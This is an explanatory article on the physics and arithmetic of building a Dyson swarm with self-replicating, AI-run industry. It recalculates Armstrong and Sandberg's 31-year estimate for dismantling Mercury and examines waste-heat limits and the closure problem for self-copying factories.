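# How fast self-replicating industry could capture the Sun's energy output

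## The Sun's output and how many doublings away it is

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, nearly all of which escapes into space. A civilisation that used all of it would count as Type II on the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by power use that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964. Kardashev calculated that humanity would need about 3,200 years to get there if its power use grew by 1% a year. Some researchers have since calculated that automated factories that build more factories could do it in decades, or even in a few years. Both estimates use the same arithmetic, but they differ in the assumed doubling time and in what would have to be true of machines, planets and heat for industry to keep doubling at that pace.

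Kardashev's original scale had three steps. Type I was roughly the energy use of the Earth in his day, Type II the output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later suggested a continuous version, described in *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020), in which Type 1 begins at 10^16 watts and each further whole number means ten billion times more power. The formula is K = (log10 P − 6) / 10, with P in watts. Humanity is at about 0.73 today, and the full output of the Sun is at 2.06.

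### Swarms, seeds and transformative AI

Most proposals involve a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. Each collector is a mirror or panel with the equipment that turns its light into usable power. The swarm is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. His one-page 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, was about how to look for extraterrestrials. Dyson wrote of a "spherical shell", and science-fiction writers took him to mean a hollow ball with people living on the inside. He corrected the mistake within the year, telling readers who had written in that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and that he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he again said that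 he had not meant a rigid structure.

Wright finds that a solid shell around a star would drift and buckle. Inside a uniform sphere the gravitational pulls of all its parts cancel, so the star and the shell exert no net force on each other, and a nudge from a passing planet sets the shell drifting towards the star. The pressure of sunlight cancels in the same way, so it does not hold the shell in place either. Buckling is an even worse problem. A shell that does not orbit has to support itself against the star's gravity. To avoid buckling, its material needs a stiffness (Young's modulus) of at least GMρ/ΔR, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the star, ρ the density of the material and ΔR the thickness of the shell. This minimum does not depend on the shell's radius, so building further from the star does not help. A shell ten metres thick with the density of water would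 need about 10^13 gigapascals, some nine orders of magnitude more than carbyne, the strongest material known. An abstract reprinted in Cowing (2025), *Ringworlds And Dyson Spheres Can Be Stable*, reports that a shell can avoid drifting where two massive bodies orbit each other, but this does not solve the buckling problem.

A collector in orbit avoids both problems because its motion balances the star's pull. A swarm also supplies power before it is complete. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes using part of the power from the first collectors to build more.

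In a self-replicating industry, the machines that mine, refine and assemble make copies of themselves as well as solar collectors. Growth starts from a seed, the first set of these machines. Its speed depends on the doubling time, which is how long total industrial capacity takes to double after accounting for delays and losses. Today's economy already copies itself in a loose sense, since factories make equipment for other factories. But people have to design, run and repair all of it, so growth is limited by the number of people, which does not double every year.

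Transformative AI is AI that can do most human work, including directing machines, and so can change growth as much as the industrial revolution did. With it, factories could produce labour as well as goods. Physical production could then accelerate as automated factories built more automated factories, which some writers call an industrial explosion.

### Forty-four doublings

How far is there to go? According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before. An exajoule is 10^18 joules and a year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so:

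600 × 10^18 J ÷ 3.16 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^13 W

The Sun's output is larger by a factor of

3.8 × 10^26 ÷ 1.9 × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^13

and the number of doublings in that factor is its logarithm to base 2, which is 44.2.

At a steady annual growth rate g, each doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy uses 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical rate and conveniently multiplies energy use by ten each century. At that rate, energy use doubles every 30.5 years, so 44.2 doublings take about 1,350 years, which is also Murphy's result.

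| Growth | Doubling time | Until use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Until use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 900 years | 3,100 years |
| 1.7% a year (the 2025 rate) | 41 years | 540 years | 1,800 years |
| 2.3% a year | 30.5 years | 400 years | 1,350 years |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 95 years | 320 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
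| One doubling a month | 1 month | 13 months | 3 years 8 months |

The number of doublings depends on the logarithm of the ratio between final and starting power, so errors in either have little effect. Starting from a seed that draws one megawatt, instead of from the whole world economy, would add 24 doublings, which would take two years at one a month or 24 years at one a year. Capturing only a tenth of the Sun's output would take about three fewer doublings. An error in the doubling time changes the total time in proportion, so the doubling time is the first thing to check when judging whether the fast estimates are right.

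Growth of this kind also leaves nearly all the construction to the end. With one doubling a year, industry would be using only about a thousandth of the Sun's output after 34 of the 44 years, and it would build half of all its capacity in the final year. Completing most of the doublings therefore doesn't rule out obstacles that appear only at a very large scale, such as a shortage of material or trouble with heat.

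### Where growth on Earth stops

The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output. Matching the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 13 doublings of present energy use, an increase of about 9,000 times. The other 31 doublings needed to match the Sun's full output would require capturing sunlight that misses the Earth.

Waste heat sets a limit earlier still. Energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever work it does on the way, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. The radiated power rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law). The Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight and absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. If human activity adds P watts of new heat, the temperature in kelvin has to rise by a factor of about

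(1 + P / 1.2 × 10^17)^(1/4)

before outgoing and incoming power balance again. Start from today's average surface temperature of about 288 K. Three degrees of warming then takes some 5 × 10^15 watts, which is only eight doublings away, or about 250 years at 2.3% growth. Boiling takes about 2.2 × 10^17 watts, between 13 and 14 doublings. This agrees with Murphy's calculation, which UC San Diego Today reported: just beyond 400 years at the same growth rate, the surface reaches the boiling point of water. The formula is crude. It leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would bring the trouble forward.

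Estimates of the date vary with the assumed growth. The astrophysicist E. J. Chaisson, quoted in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, expects roughly 3 °C of such heating within 1,000 years. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) apply the same physics to Earth-like planets in general and ask how long one could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use grew exponentially.

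This heat limit does not depend on carbon dioxide emissions. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy stresses that it applies whatever the energy technology, including fusion. Solar power is a partial exception. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that solar power redirects heat the Earth would have received anyway, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat, though dark panels do absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. But the land available for solar panels is limited. By Murphy's figures, panels with 20% efficiency covering all the land on Earth would meet demand for only about 275 more years at 2.3% annual growth, or nine doublings.

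So industry on Earth could double eight or nine times, or perhaps 13 times if one ignores comfort and survival. If it doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about a decade. The remaining 31 or more doublings have to happen in space, using machines that work there and material from space.

### Dyson's 3,000 years and Carrigan's doubt

Dyson's 1960 paper contains the main quantities in the modern argument. He used them to try to persuade astronomers that a very old civilisation would probably have surrounded its star, and that its waste heat would show up as infrared light at wavelengths around 10 microns. To make this believable, he took the solar system as a model and asked whether the Sun could be surrounded.

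In a passage quoted in Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet*, Dyson started from a human energy supply of 10^13 watts, an estimate he called generous. He wrote that population and industry could grow by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years at 1% a year. (His figure for the Sun's output is 4 × 10^13 times his figure for the human energy supply, but at 1% growth the difference adds only a few centuries.) He chose Jupiter for material, and estimated that taking it apart and rearranging it would require about 10^37 joules, or 800 years of the Sun's entire output. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, forming a layer two to three metres thick. That would be enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight.

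Dyson concluded that we should expect an intelligent species to enclose its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. He meant that this might have happened elsewhere, and said explicitly that he was not predicting it for the solar system. In 2008 he called the idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), but the physics was serious. In the 1998 interview he described how one might dismantle a planet by making it part of an enormous electric motor and spinning it faster and faster until its equator flew off. He added that he was not advocating this.

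The physicist Richard Carrigan was more sceptical. His paper *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) describes a search of an infrared satellite's catalogue for such objects, which found at best a few ambiguous candidates. In an appendix on how to build one, he pointed out that Dyson's estimate of 800 years assumes the Sun's whole output, which would not be available until the swarm was complete. Carrigan called this a bootstrap problem, because power is scarce at first and rises only as the collecting area grows. He judged that construction would probably take "much longer than" a thousand years. For comparison, he mentioned cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took between a hundred and a thousand years.

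The comparison with cathedrals is weak, because self-copying machines are supposed to build more workers, which masons cannot do. Exponential growth also answers the bootstrap problem fairly well, since starting small only adds a fixed number of doublings. The 800 years are harder to dismiss. If Jupiter is taken apart with solar power, the work can go no faster than the Sun supplies the energy, however short the doubling time. Dyson's number is probably too high, though. The gravitational binding energy of a planet is the least energy needed to pull it completely apart against its own gravity. For a uniform sphere it is 3GM²/5R, where M is the planet's mass and R its radius. For Jupiter this gives about 2 × 10^36 joules, or some 170 years of the Sun's output, which is still much longer than "decades". Allowing for the planet's dense centre raises the figure somewhat.

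The fast estimates avoid this lower limit by using far less matter. A swarm that only collects power needs no living space and no layer metres thick, and Carrigan suggested that its parts might be thin solar panels or silicon chips. For this reason, the best-known estimate, in which machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, uses a much smaller planet.

### The argument behind the fast estimates

The arguments differ in their details but share the same basic structure. If the doubling time in premise 3 is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated time is wrong by the same factor, but if premise 1 is false, there is no date to calculate.

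1. A seed of machines can build complete copies of itself in space, out of material and energy that it finds there, with little or nothing sent from Earth.
2. Transformative AI can design, run and repair these machines, so that the number of human workers no longer limits growth.
3. Industry of this kind can double in a year or less, and can keep up that pace through most of the 44 doublings.
4. The machines can shed their waste heat fast enough to keep working at that speed, even while they are dismantling a planet.
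5. Collectors can be light enough, and suitable matter plentiful enough, for a small planet such as Mercury to supply the whole swarm.
6. New collectors start to deliver power soon after the machines mine the material for them, and they repay the energy spent on making them quickly enough to drive the next round of building.
7. Therefore a civilisation with transformative AI could reach Type II within decades of starting, and perhaps within a few years.

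## The estimate that Mercury could be dismantled in 31 years

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute calculated that automated machines could dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of intelligent life if it is at all common. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could reach other galaxies using little of its star's energy. They estimated that launching small self-copying probes at every galaxy humans could ever reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, hence the title. Collecting that output requires a swarm, so section 4 of the paper works out how to build one.

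The exact construction time hardly matters to that argument, so the 31-year figure did not need to be an accurate forecast. A probe takes millions of years to reach another galaxy, and a swarm that took 300 years to build would have served just as well. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, a talk about the same work, Armstrong (2018) remarked that even a few thousand years "rounds to zero on a cosmic scale".

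### Why Mercury

The planets hold most of the solid material within reach, and Mercury is the one nearest the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg put the swarm at about Mercury's own distance, 5.79 × 10^10 metres, so that the material would not have far to go. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Mercury has a mass of 3.30 × 10^23 kilograms, about 70% of it metal (mostly iron) and 30% silicate rock. If half of that ends up as reflecting surface, spread evenly over the sphere, each square metre gets

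0.5 × 3.30 × 10^23 kg ÷ 4.21 × 10^22 m² = 3.92 kg

As solid iron, 3.92 kilograms per square metre would make a sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample. They picture large mirrors made of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. The mirrors would concentrate sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, and the other half of the planet could supply material for these if needed. The 3.92 kilograms is the mass available for each square metre and does not come from a collector design. In his talk, Armstrong described taking a planet apart as the conservative option, because with better materials the swarm could be so thin that a large asteroid would supply enough material.

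The paper puts Mercury's gravitational binding energy at 1.80 × 10^30 joules, which is also roughly what the formula for a uniform sphere gives. At the Sun's full output that is

1.80 × 10^30 J ÷ 3.8 × 10^26 W ≈ 4,700 seconds

or 79 minutes, against about 170 years for Jupiter. A finished swarm could therefore supply the energy almost at once. At the start, of course, there is no swarm.

### The five assumptions

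Armstrong and Sandberg, building on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, propose dismantling Mercury through a feedback loop. Machines launch some material, turn it into collectors, and use the power from those collectors to launch more. The estimated speed of the loop depends on five assumptions.

1. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power on Mercury, after all the losses in concentrating it, converting it and beaming it back.
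2. The first power source is a single square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the power goes into launching material, for instance with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic tracks that throw material off a planet without rockets. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing the material, or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn material into collectors and put them in the right orbit. This is the processing lag, the delay between mining material and the moment the collector made from it starts to deliver power.
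5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The paper gives physical reasons for the third assumption. Throwing a kilogram off Mercury fast enough to escape takes about nine megajoules, while chemical bonds hold less than one megajoule per mole, so launching and chemistry need comparable amounts of energy. The paper gives much less support for the five-year figure, comparing it only with the 88 days Mercury takes to go round the Sun. Five years is therefore a generous allowance for moving a collector into its orbit, but the comparison is little help in estimating how long it takes to refine ore and build a working power plant from it.

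All five are averages over a process that would change a great deal. According to the paper, placing the first collectors in orbit would be trivial, but placing the last ones among all the others would be harder. The surface contains less iron than the core, so early mining would produce more waste. The core is also hot, and the machines would have to cool it somehow, though they might also draw power from the heat.

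With these numbers Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

### Rebuilding the calculation

The paper prints no equation for the feedback, but the assumptions are enough to write one down. At Mercury's distance each square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight. A third of that, 3,000 watts, becomes usable power, and a tenth of the usable power, 300 watts, goes into launching. The 3.92 kilograms for one new square metre need about 35 megajoules to escape Mercury. So the time a collector needs to launch the material for its own replacement is

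35 × 10^6 J ÷ 300 W ≈ 117,000 seconds

or 1.4 days. Because launching takes a fixed tenth of all the energy, this is also the collector's energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce as much energy as was spent on building it. In a year one square metre of collector launches the material for about 269 more.

Let A(t) be the area of collectors at work after t years. The collectors that start work today come from material that the machines launched five years ago, with the power they had then. So

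dA/dt = k · A(t − 5 years), with k ≈ 269 per year

and A starts at one square kilometre.

For the first five years the power supply does not grow at all. The one square kilometre of panels launches 33 kilograms a second, about 2,900 tonnes a day, and all of it goes into the queue for processing. By the fifth anniversary the queue holds 5 million tonnes, enough for 1,345 square kilometres. Then the first new collectors switch on, and from that day another square kilometre arrives every 1.4 days. After ten years the machines have about 1,350 times the power they began with, and the material for the second generation, launched with that rising supply, starts to come through. The exact solution adds up the generations:

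A(t) = Σ kⁿ (t − 5n)ⁿ / n!

where n counts the generations (the seed array is n = 0) and the sum runs over every generation that has had time to appear, meaning 5n ≤ t.

| Years since the start | Collectors at work (km²) | Share of usable material already launched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | almost none |
| 10 | 1,350 | almost none |
| 20 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.0003% |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 0.09% |
| 30 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 22% |
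| 31.5 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 100% |
| 36.5 | 4.2 × 10^16 | 100% |

The last launch comes after 31.5 years, within about three months of the published figure, and 99% of the material leaves in the last four years, which also matches the published account. About 94% of the finished swarm belongs to the sixth generation. Armstrong and Sandberg write that exponential growth completes the dismantling in a small number of cycles, which here means six five-year waits plus some time to launch.

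The last two rows of the table matter for estimating when a civilisation could reach Type II. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, but the full swarm is not working until about year 36. When the last material leaves the planet, only about 0.35% of the swarm is working, and the rest is still in the five-year queue. Even when the swarm is complete, collectors that are one-third efficient deliver about a third of the Sun's output as usable power.

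It is also unclear whether dismantling Mercury "completely" includes removing the waste. The rebuilt model matches the published date if the machines launch only the useful half of the planet and leave behind the rest, which would have more than twice the mass of the Moon. If the waste has to leave as well, every square metre of collector takes twice as much launch energy, the payback time rises to 2.7 days and k falls to 134. The last launch then comes after about 36 years and the last collector starts after about 41. Doubling the launch energy therefore adds only four or five years.

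### Five years is not the doubling time

The five years can't be the time the whole industry takes to double, though readers often assume it is. Growing from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10^16 requires about 55 doublings, which at five years each would take about 275 years, almost nine times the published 31 years.

The real doubling time comes from the equation. After the first few generations the steps blur together and the area grows at a steady rate λ, so that A is proportional to e^(λt). Putting that into the equation gives

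λ = k · e^(−5λ)

which has the solution λ ≈ 1.10 per year. The doubling time is ln 2 / λ, or about 7.6 months (8.5 months if the waste has to be launched too). Fifty-five doublings at 7.6 months take 35 years, and the slow start adds most of two more.

The doubling time is much shorter than the five-year lag because each collector needs only 1.4 days to gather the energy to make another. By the time its first successor is ready, the material for more than 1,300 others is already on its way.

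The lag still determines how fast the loop runs, because it is by far the longest delay. The next table changes only the lag and keeps the paper's other assumptions.

| Processing lag | Doubling time | Last material leaves Mercury | Last collector starts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 months | 56 years | 66 years |
| 5 years | 7.6 months | 31.5 years | 36.5 years |
| 2 years | 3.5 months | 15 years | 17 years |
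| 1 year | 2 months | 8.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 1 month | 9 days | 16 months | 17 months |
| None | 23 hours | 52 days | 52 days |

If the waste also has to leave Mercury, the full swarm takes 11 years with a one-year lag and just under two years with a one-month lag. Armstrong himself thinks the published figure is too long. He called it "completely unrealistic", arguing that a civilisation able to do this at all would do it in 15 years or less, which corresponds to a lag of about two years in the model.

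The table also shows that cutting the lag by a factor of 60, from five years to one month, cuts the dismantling time only by a factor of 23. This is because the payback time takes up more of each cycle as the lag gets shorter. Dividing the 31 years by an assumed speed-up in processing would therefore give too short a time.

### How much the other assumptions matter

The disassembly time depends only weakly on the power supply. If the collectors delivered a tenth as much power to Mercury as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the last launch would come after about 50 years. With a hundredth as much, it would come after about 97. In discussing the robustness of their result, Armstrong and Sandberg write that the disassembly time "scales linearly with the available energy", which would imply 300 years at a tenth of the power. Their own feedback model gives a much smaller increase, because each collector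 would still return the energy invested in it within two weeks and would spend most of each cycle waiting.

An early objection, World of Weird Things' *why we won't build a dyson sphere soon* (2012), argued that transmission is the fatal flaw, because a microwave beam spreads out and most of the energy would never arrive. The post was mainly about beaming power to Earth, where such losses might make the project uneconomic. Losing 99% of the energy, on top of the losses already assumed, would extend the dismantling of Mercury to about a century but would not prevent it.

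The size of the seed matters even less. A first array of 1,000 square kilometres would shorten the process by about six years, and one of 1,000 square metres would lengthen it by about six. Armstrong guessed that humanity could put the one-square-kilometre array on Mercury in about 15 years "if the entire world felt like it".

The equation tracks energy and waiting time but has no term for the mines, refineries, mass drivers and orbital factories that handle the material. These must grow as fast as the power supply, or the extra power goes unused. At the five-year mark, when the first new collectors arrive, the supply doubles in 1.4 days. Five years later, the mass drivers must launch nearly 4 million tonnes a day instead of 2,900. By the end, in the rebuilt model, they launch about 5 × 10^15 kilograms a second. Spread over Mercury's present surface, that is 65 kilograms a second from every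 square metre, and an equal mass must be dug up and left behind. The ground would sink by about two centimetres a second.

In his talk Armstrong mentioned that the mining equipment and factories get built "as we go along", but in the calculation they require no material and take no time to build. This omission matters more than any uncertainty about efficiency. If a complete set of mining and launching machines takes longer than 7.6 months to copy itself, that replication time sets the pace instead of the processing lag. With a replication time of two years, 55 doublings would take 110 years. The equation also leaves out heat, and in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* thequantummilkman argues that the planet's surface would become too hot for launch equipment well before the dismantling was finished.

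Armstrong and Sandberg derive a doubling time of a year or less from premise 6, that collectors start work soon and quickly repay the energy used to make them, and they assume that the machines keep up. They therefore do not establish premise 3, that industry can double that fast.

### Where the 174 years and the 50 years come from

Most of the other numbers still circulating for this project go back to 2012, when Armstrong gave a lecture on the idea and the futurist George Dvorsky wrote it up.

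The most persistent alternative estimate is 174 years. According to Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let's Solve the Energy Crisis*, Alex Knapp of Forbes asked the astronomer Phil Plait about Dvorsky's article, and Plait estimated that dismantling Mercury would take 2 × 10^30 joules. Knapp then calculated that the first collectors would need 120 trillion years to produce that much energy, and that even a complete sphere around the Sun would need 174 years. He concluded that anyone who could find so much energy in advance would have no use for a Dyson sphere.

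The second figure is wrong by a factor of about a million. At 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the Sun emits 2 × 10^30 joules in 88 minutes. A swarm would take 174 years to deliver that much only if it supplied about a millionth of the Sun's output, so the error is probably a slip in the units. The reasoning also wrongly assumes that all the energy must be found in advance, when the early collectors can supply the energy to build the later ones. World of Weird Things spotted this at the time, though it agreed that the project was a bad idea. Knapp stood by his energy balance even after someone pointed this out to him.

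The meaning of the 174-year figure changed as it was repeated. Boyle's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* correctly reported it as the time needed to recover the energy spent. Vice described it as the time a complete sphere would take to dismantle Mercury. Felton's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* (2024) presented it, right after a passage from Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, as a cautious estimate of how long the dismantling would take if people went about it slowly. No calculation supports that reading, and there is no reason to treat 174 years as a second estimate alongside 31.

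The figure of roughly 50 years has a more reputable source. *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* (Pomeroy, 2017) summarises a 2012 lecture by Armstrong in which robots use up Mercury's raw materials in about that time. The published paper's figure of 31 years is the better one to use, because the paper came after the lecture and states its assumptions.

### Exploratory engineering and when the clock starts

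The 31 years begin when self-replicating machines are already on Mercury with a working array of solar panels. The method behind the estimate can't be used to predict when that will happen.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, citing the engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in a 1992 book on molecular machines. Exploratory engineers look for techniques that nobody can use yet but that known physics allows and people could plausibly develop one day. They try to show that a design is physically possible, using cautious estimates wherever they can. Armstrong and Sandberg write that checking whether a device is possible is the easy part, while working out when, how or whether anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task".

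"Eternity in Six Hours" makes two general assumptions to separate the plausible from the merely possible. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Living things copy themselves and think, so self-copying machines and artificial intelligence must be achievable in some form, perhaps through reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains rather than robots. The second is that any task that can be performed can be automated. Together they imply that a planet's size is no obstacle, because machines that can take apart a small piece of it and build more machines can repeat the process on the rest.

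The first assumption supports less of the estimate than it seems to. An acorn does build a solar-powered factory for making more acorns, as the paper says. But no organism smelts iron in a vacuum or builds an electromagnetic launcher, so nature has examples of self-copying but none of the kind needed to dismantle Mercury.

The paper assumes that self-copying machines and AI will plausibly be available "over the next few millennia", but people who quote the 31 years seldom include that phrase. Some of the confusion comes from the paper itself, because its closing discussion also says the project could start on a timescale of decades. Someone who reads only that passage could easily take it as a date. Dvorsky's summary, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *How to build a Dyson sphere in five (relatively) easy steps*, said humanity would get started "in about 25 to 50 years". When the Daily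 Mail reported that scientists aimed to begin within 25 years, Armstrong said he would like to meet those scientists.

Transformative AI could shorten the wait, perhaps by a lot, which is why a calculation about aliens now turns up in arguments about AI. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, cite the calculation as a striking example of exploratory engineering. They complain that people who expect Dyson swarms a few years after the automation of AI research have thought hard about how capable the AI will be but very little about how hard the swarm is to build. They want studies that add explicit assumptions about AI to this kind of engineering and estimate how much sooner a technology would arrive with an army of AIs that match human abilities, and how much sooner if those AIs worked a hundred times faster. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper assumes AI as a component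 but does not estimate how quickly it could design the rest.

Denain and Ho cite successful examples to answer the charge that the method never works, but they admit that they chose those examples to make the point and that the record might look worse if all the failures were known. They also think the method is easier than forecasting, because it only has to show that a plausible route to some technology exists given enough resources.

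Armstrong and Sandberg argue that their overall plan is robust because most of the steps have alternatives, so if one kind of launcher fails, another should work. This is a fair argument for launchers, but it is much less convincing for the step that the whole schedule depends on, in which machines far from any human keep making more machines. In his talk, Armstrong called this step the main assumption. With it, even an inefficient process would take Mercury apart within decades, but without it nobody would do so "in any reasonable amount of time". The blogger at World of Weird Things doubted this step because equipment in space breaks and missions fail when nobody is near enough to make repairs.

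## Whether a factory could copy itself in space

The assumption that machines far from any human could keep making more machines combines two claims. The first is that a machine can, in principle, build a complete copy of itself, which the mathematician John von Neumann showed in the mid-twentieth century. The second, which nobody has yet shown, is that real machines could do this on the Moon or Mercury, starting from rock and sunlight.

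### Von Neumann's constructor

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, reviews the old arguments against self-copying machines. One was that a machine can only make something simpler than itself, just as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Another was that a machine would need a description of itself to work from, and because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

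Von Neumann's answer was the universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine made from a given set of parts if it has the instructions. He pictured it in a "sea" of spare parts, with an arm and a tape of instructions. The constructor picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together. Once the new body is complete, the constructor copies its own tape onto a blank one in the new machine and switches the machine on.

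The constructor avoids an endless chain of descriptions by using the tape twice. It first follows the tape as instructions, then copies it without interpreting it, so the tape has to describe only the constructor's body. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

Von Neumann only sketched this machine, and he used a simpler model for a rigorous proof. The model is an endless chequerboard on which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes one pattern that copies itself on this board, with a body of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the instructions.

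The proof assumes that the parts already exist, and von Neumann knew how much of the difficulty this leaves out. If the parts are complicated enough, copying becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. A factory on Mercury would be at the other extreme, because it would have only soil to make its parts from.

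### Closure and the last one percent

A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up the NASA study's lunar factory, divide closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can work matter in every way needed to build itself, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work itself. They add that the factory must be able to make enough of every part, fast enough.

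Adding a machine to make a missing part usually introduces other parts that the factory can't make. A factory that can't make ball bearings, for example, needs a bearing machine, which may contain such parts. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list of missing parts ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is r, a factory that starts with N kinds of part ends up with N / (1 − r). A thousand kinds grow to 2,000 if r is 0.5, to 10,000 if it is 0.9 and to 100,000 if it is 0.99. Whether a seed factory is small enough to launch therefore depends on how close r is to 1.

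Early studies of factories in space put closure at 90–96% of mass, with Earth supplying the rest as "vitamin parts", such as chips and precision instruments. Freitas and Zachary took this figure, which is often attributed to the NASA factory, from studies of plants that did not copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later effort by volunteers to update the NASA design. They aim for 99% closure by weight and expect the last 1% to be slow and difficult.

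That 1% matters a great deal. Take a seed of 100 tonnes, all of it from Earth, that doubles again and again and imports a fixed share f of everything it builds. After n doublings the imports come to

f × 100 × (2ⁿ − 1) tonnes

| Share imported | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings | After 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 t | 10 million t | 11 billion t |
| 4% | 4,100 t | 4.2 million t | 4.3 billion t |
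| 1% | 1,000 t | 1.05 million t | 1.07 billion t |
| 0.01% | 10 t | 10,500 t | 11 million t |

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, estimates that humanity launched 16,200 tonnes of payload between 1990 and 2010. If 1% of the factories' mass had to come from Earth, they would need 65 times that much after 20 doublings and 66,000 times after 30. Launching it to low Earth orbit at $1,400 a kilogram, Shubov's figure for the cheapest rocket of 2020, would cost $1.5 trillion after 20 doublings and $1,500 trillion after 30. Armstrong and Sandberg's finished swarm would weigh about 1.65 × 10^23 kilograms, half as much as Mercury. If 1% of that had to come from Earth, the imports would weigh about 1.65 × 10^21 kilograms, more than all the water in Earth's oceans (about 1.4 × 10^21).

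Suppose Earth sends a fixed 10,000 tonnes of parts a year. With a 1% gap, the factory can add at most a million tonnes a year, however large it gets. A factory that doubles every year reaches that ceiling after about 13 doublings, then grows linearly. Cutting the gap to 0.1% adds only 3.3 doublings. To keep growing exponentially, the factory has to close the gap completely or have another supplier that grows as fast as it does.

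The gap can shrink as the factory grows, though. A 100-tonne seed can't include a chip plant, but a 100,000-tonne factory perhaps could. With a 1% gap, the first ten doublings would require only about 1,000 tonnes of imports, which is a large but imaginable launch programme. The factory can therefore start with incomplete closure, provided that it closes the gap within its first ten or fifteen doublings.

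### Designs for a self-copying factory

NASA's design is still the best known. It starts as a 100-tonne seed on the lunar surface, which unfolds over a year into a disc 120 metres across. Five robots pave the ground by melting soil with focused sunlight, and others strip-mine a ring around the edge. Inside, one section extracts elements from the soil using hydrofluoric acid, a second makes parts, and a third assembles them. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone today.

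After the set-up year, the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year. Freitas and Zachary did not calculate that one-year replication time from the machinery. They call it a "trial" value, chosen much as they chose the 100 tonnes, and describe the masses and power figures as crude estimates meant to prove a principle. They also write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than four billion after 18, assuming that every machine always cooperates on the next unit and so starts contributing at once. If each factory builds only its own copy, their other formula gives 51,000 tonnes a year after ten years and 13 million after 18. The 18-year figure is then about 300 times lower than with cooperation.

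Freitas's 1980 interstellar probe is much slower. A 443-tonne seed lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows for 500 years into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then takes another 500 years to build and fuel one new probe of 10.7 million tonnes, about 94% of which is fuel. The seed doubles only about every 52 years because Freitas allowed 500 years for growth and sized the machines to fit. By his calculation, the seed would need 390,000 years to build a probe without growing first.

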